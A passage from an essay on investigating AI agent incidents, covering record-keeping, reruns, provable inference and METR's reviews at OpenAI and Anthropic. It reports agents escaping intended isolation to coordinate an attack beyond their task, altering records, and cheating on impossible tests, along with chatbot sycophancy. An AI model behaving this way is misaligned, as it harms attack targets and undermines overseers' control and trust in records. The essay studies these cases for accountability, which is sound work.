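Other records concerned the people involved. A camera in the car showed the safety driver looking down, and a streaming service's records showed her phone was playing a television programme. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

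A language model's log is richer than the car's but less reliable. The car's software used each recorded classification in its next calculation, so the NTSB could follow the steps. The chain of thought in a language model's log may leave out whatever influenced the action most.

### System, context and error

Accident investigators in other industries have long looked for chains of causes that run from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach to AI agents, using three categories of cause: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses, including its training, standing instructions and scaffold. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available on a particular occasion. Cognitive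 errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. They are closest to the harm, but they arise from the system and contextual factors.

In the refund case, training that rewarded closing complaints would be a system factor, the five-star note and the unrestricted refund tool would be contextual factors, and mistaking a late parcel for a lost one would be a cognitive error. After finding the error, investigators would still have to ask what made it likely. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice when a limit on requests blocks the lookup. Someone who read only the advice might blame the model's reasoning, although the model never received the order history.

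The categories overlap, since a note that stays in the agent's file is both context and part of the system. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise analysts to choose the category that best helps them find a remedy.

Two examples from 2025 suggest that deployment choices are easier to trace than training choices. In May, the Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, traced this to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions, which anyone with both versions could find by comparing them. A month earlier, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem.

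### Records to keep

Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and to share them with investigators. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain sensitive material such as chains of thought, because companies contribute voluntarily.

To investigate the refund properly, the shop and the developer would need to have saved five things:

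- **The exact model version.** A product name isn't enough, because the developer may replace the weights behind it. The record should also include the sampling settings and the version of the scaffold.
- **The full context.** This means everything the model read before it acted, including hidden instructions, notes and any summary that replaced older text. The chat that the customer saw is only part of it.
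- **The tool outputs.** If the agent looked up the parcel, the log should contain the exact reply it received, including any error message.
- **The random draws.** An investigator needs both the random numbers and the sampling method to replay them.
- **A snapshot of the environment.** A rerun may need the order database, files and permissions as they were at that moment.

The shop holds some of these records and the developer holds others, so neither can reconstruct the event alone. Both should store their records where the agent can't change them. These logs contain private messages and addresses, so companies have a good reason not to keep everything forever. But a company that deletes too much may struggle in court, since European judges can presume a defect when a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.

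### Why a rerun can still diverge

Even with the same records, a rerun may take a different course. The rounding differences that led a Qwen model to give 80 different answers to one request can also change an agent's next step, and each change affects everything after it. If a rerun has a 1% chance of departing from the original at each step, about 13% of reruns will still match it after 200 steps.

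Feeding the model the logged text avoids this problem, but it can't show what would have happened without the note. Once an investigator removes the note, the model has to generate the rest of the text itself, and it may make requests that the original agent never made.

Those requests are a problem if they go to live outside services, because the replies may have changed. By the time anyone reruns the refund, the tracking page will show the parcel as delivered. A recording can supply the old page only if the original agent opened it. When Anthropic reran its incidents, it used a Claude model to make up the missing replies, and it warns that these could not perfectly reproduce the original environment. If the runs with and without the note use the same simulator, some of its flaws will affect both equally, so the difference between their refund rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

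### Checking which model replied

The shop rents its model, so it may not know which model it was using. The provider could send some requests to a cheaper model, or an intruder could alter the replies. An investigator with access to the weights can check whether the model named in the log would have chosen the same tokens. Suppose that, given the same preceding text and random numbers, the right model picks the logged token 99% of the time and a cheaper substitute 90% of the time. In a 300-token reply, the investigator would expect about three mismatches from the right model and 30 from the substitute.

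Without the weights, the shop would need a cryptographic proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that provides one. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights, then produces a proof for each reply. The customer can check each proof against the fingerprint in about 17 seconds, without seeing the weights. Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights.

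Producing FlashProve's proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary processing of the same text. That is a large improvement on the slowdown in the thousands that *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported for such methods in February. However, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, which an agent's notes and history would soon exceed. The system also covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and doesn't sample at random.

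Commercial models usually work differently from the whole-number version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies Llama had produced in the ordinary way matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the provider substituted another model. A successful proof would show which model produced a reply, but not why the model wrote it or whether the scaffold carried it out correctly.

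### METR's proposal and six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators depend on companies for most of these records. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants these investigations to establish what the agents did, what their motives were and how those motives arose in training. Investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also see what happens when the developer removes parts of the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

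METR's investigation at OpenAI was much smaller. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days there over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions that OpenAI had agreed to. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern, so the claims about training and stable dispositions remained largely open.

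The investigators learned that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In their chains of thought, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. This is direct, though not conclusive, evidence that they knew this and disregarded it. METR also thinks the test contributed, because an estimated 30 to 40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

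Rerunning the agents with solvable tasks would be the obvious way to test what caused the attack, but the investigators couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but it also prevented experiments like this.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens, so the investigators left most of the analysis to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that about 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on. The assistants made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint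 of the agents they were reading about. METR did not catch the assistants lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

The return visits made the evidence much better. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It supplied a broader set after the investigators pointed out gaps. The investigators checked that set by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The agents had altered some of the records, but every alteration METR found was small and obvious.

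OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought. METR says these restrictions kept out nothing important to its conclusions, except what it notes in the text. It also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill for the next case is not fully independent.

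### Access to Anthropic

METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers interviews with staff and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Outside scrutiny was useful before the investigation began. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While collecting material for METR, it discovered that this search had missed some transcripts, and it found the fourth incident among them.

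Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people have company hardware and can use internal systems, but can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture would make it harder to trace a circuit, but needn't prevent anyone from rerunning an incident. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

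The terms of access vary widely, even between the same two organisations. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

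That assessment concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation of the break-ins. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the break-ins by early December 2026. If Anthropic redacts METR's report on them as heavily, a person harmed in one of the incidents could learn what METR concluded but might need a court order to obtain the evidence.
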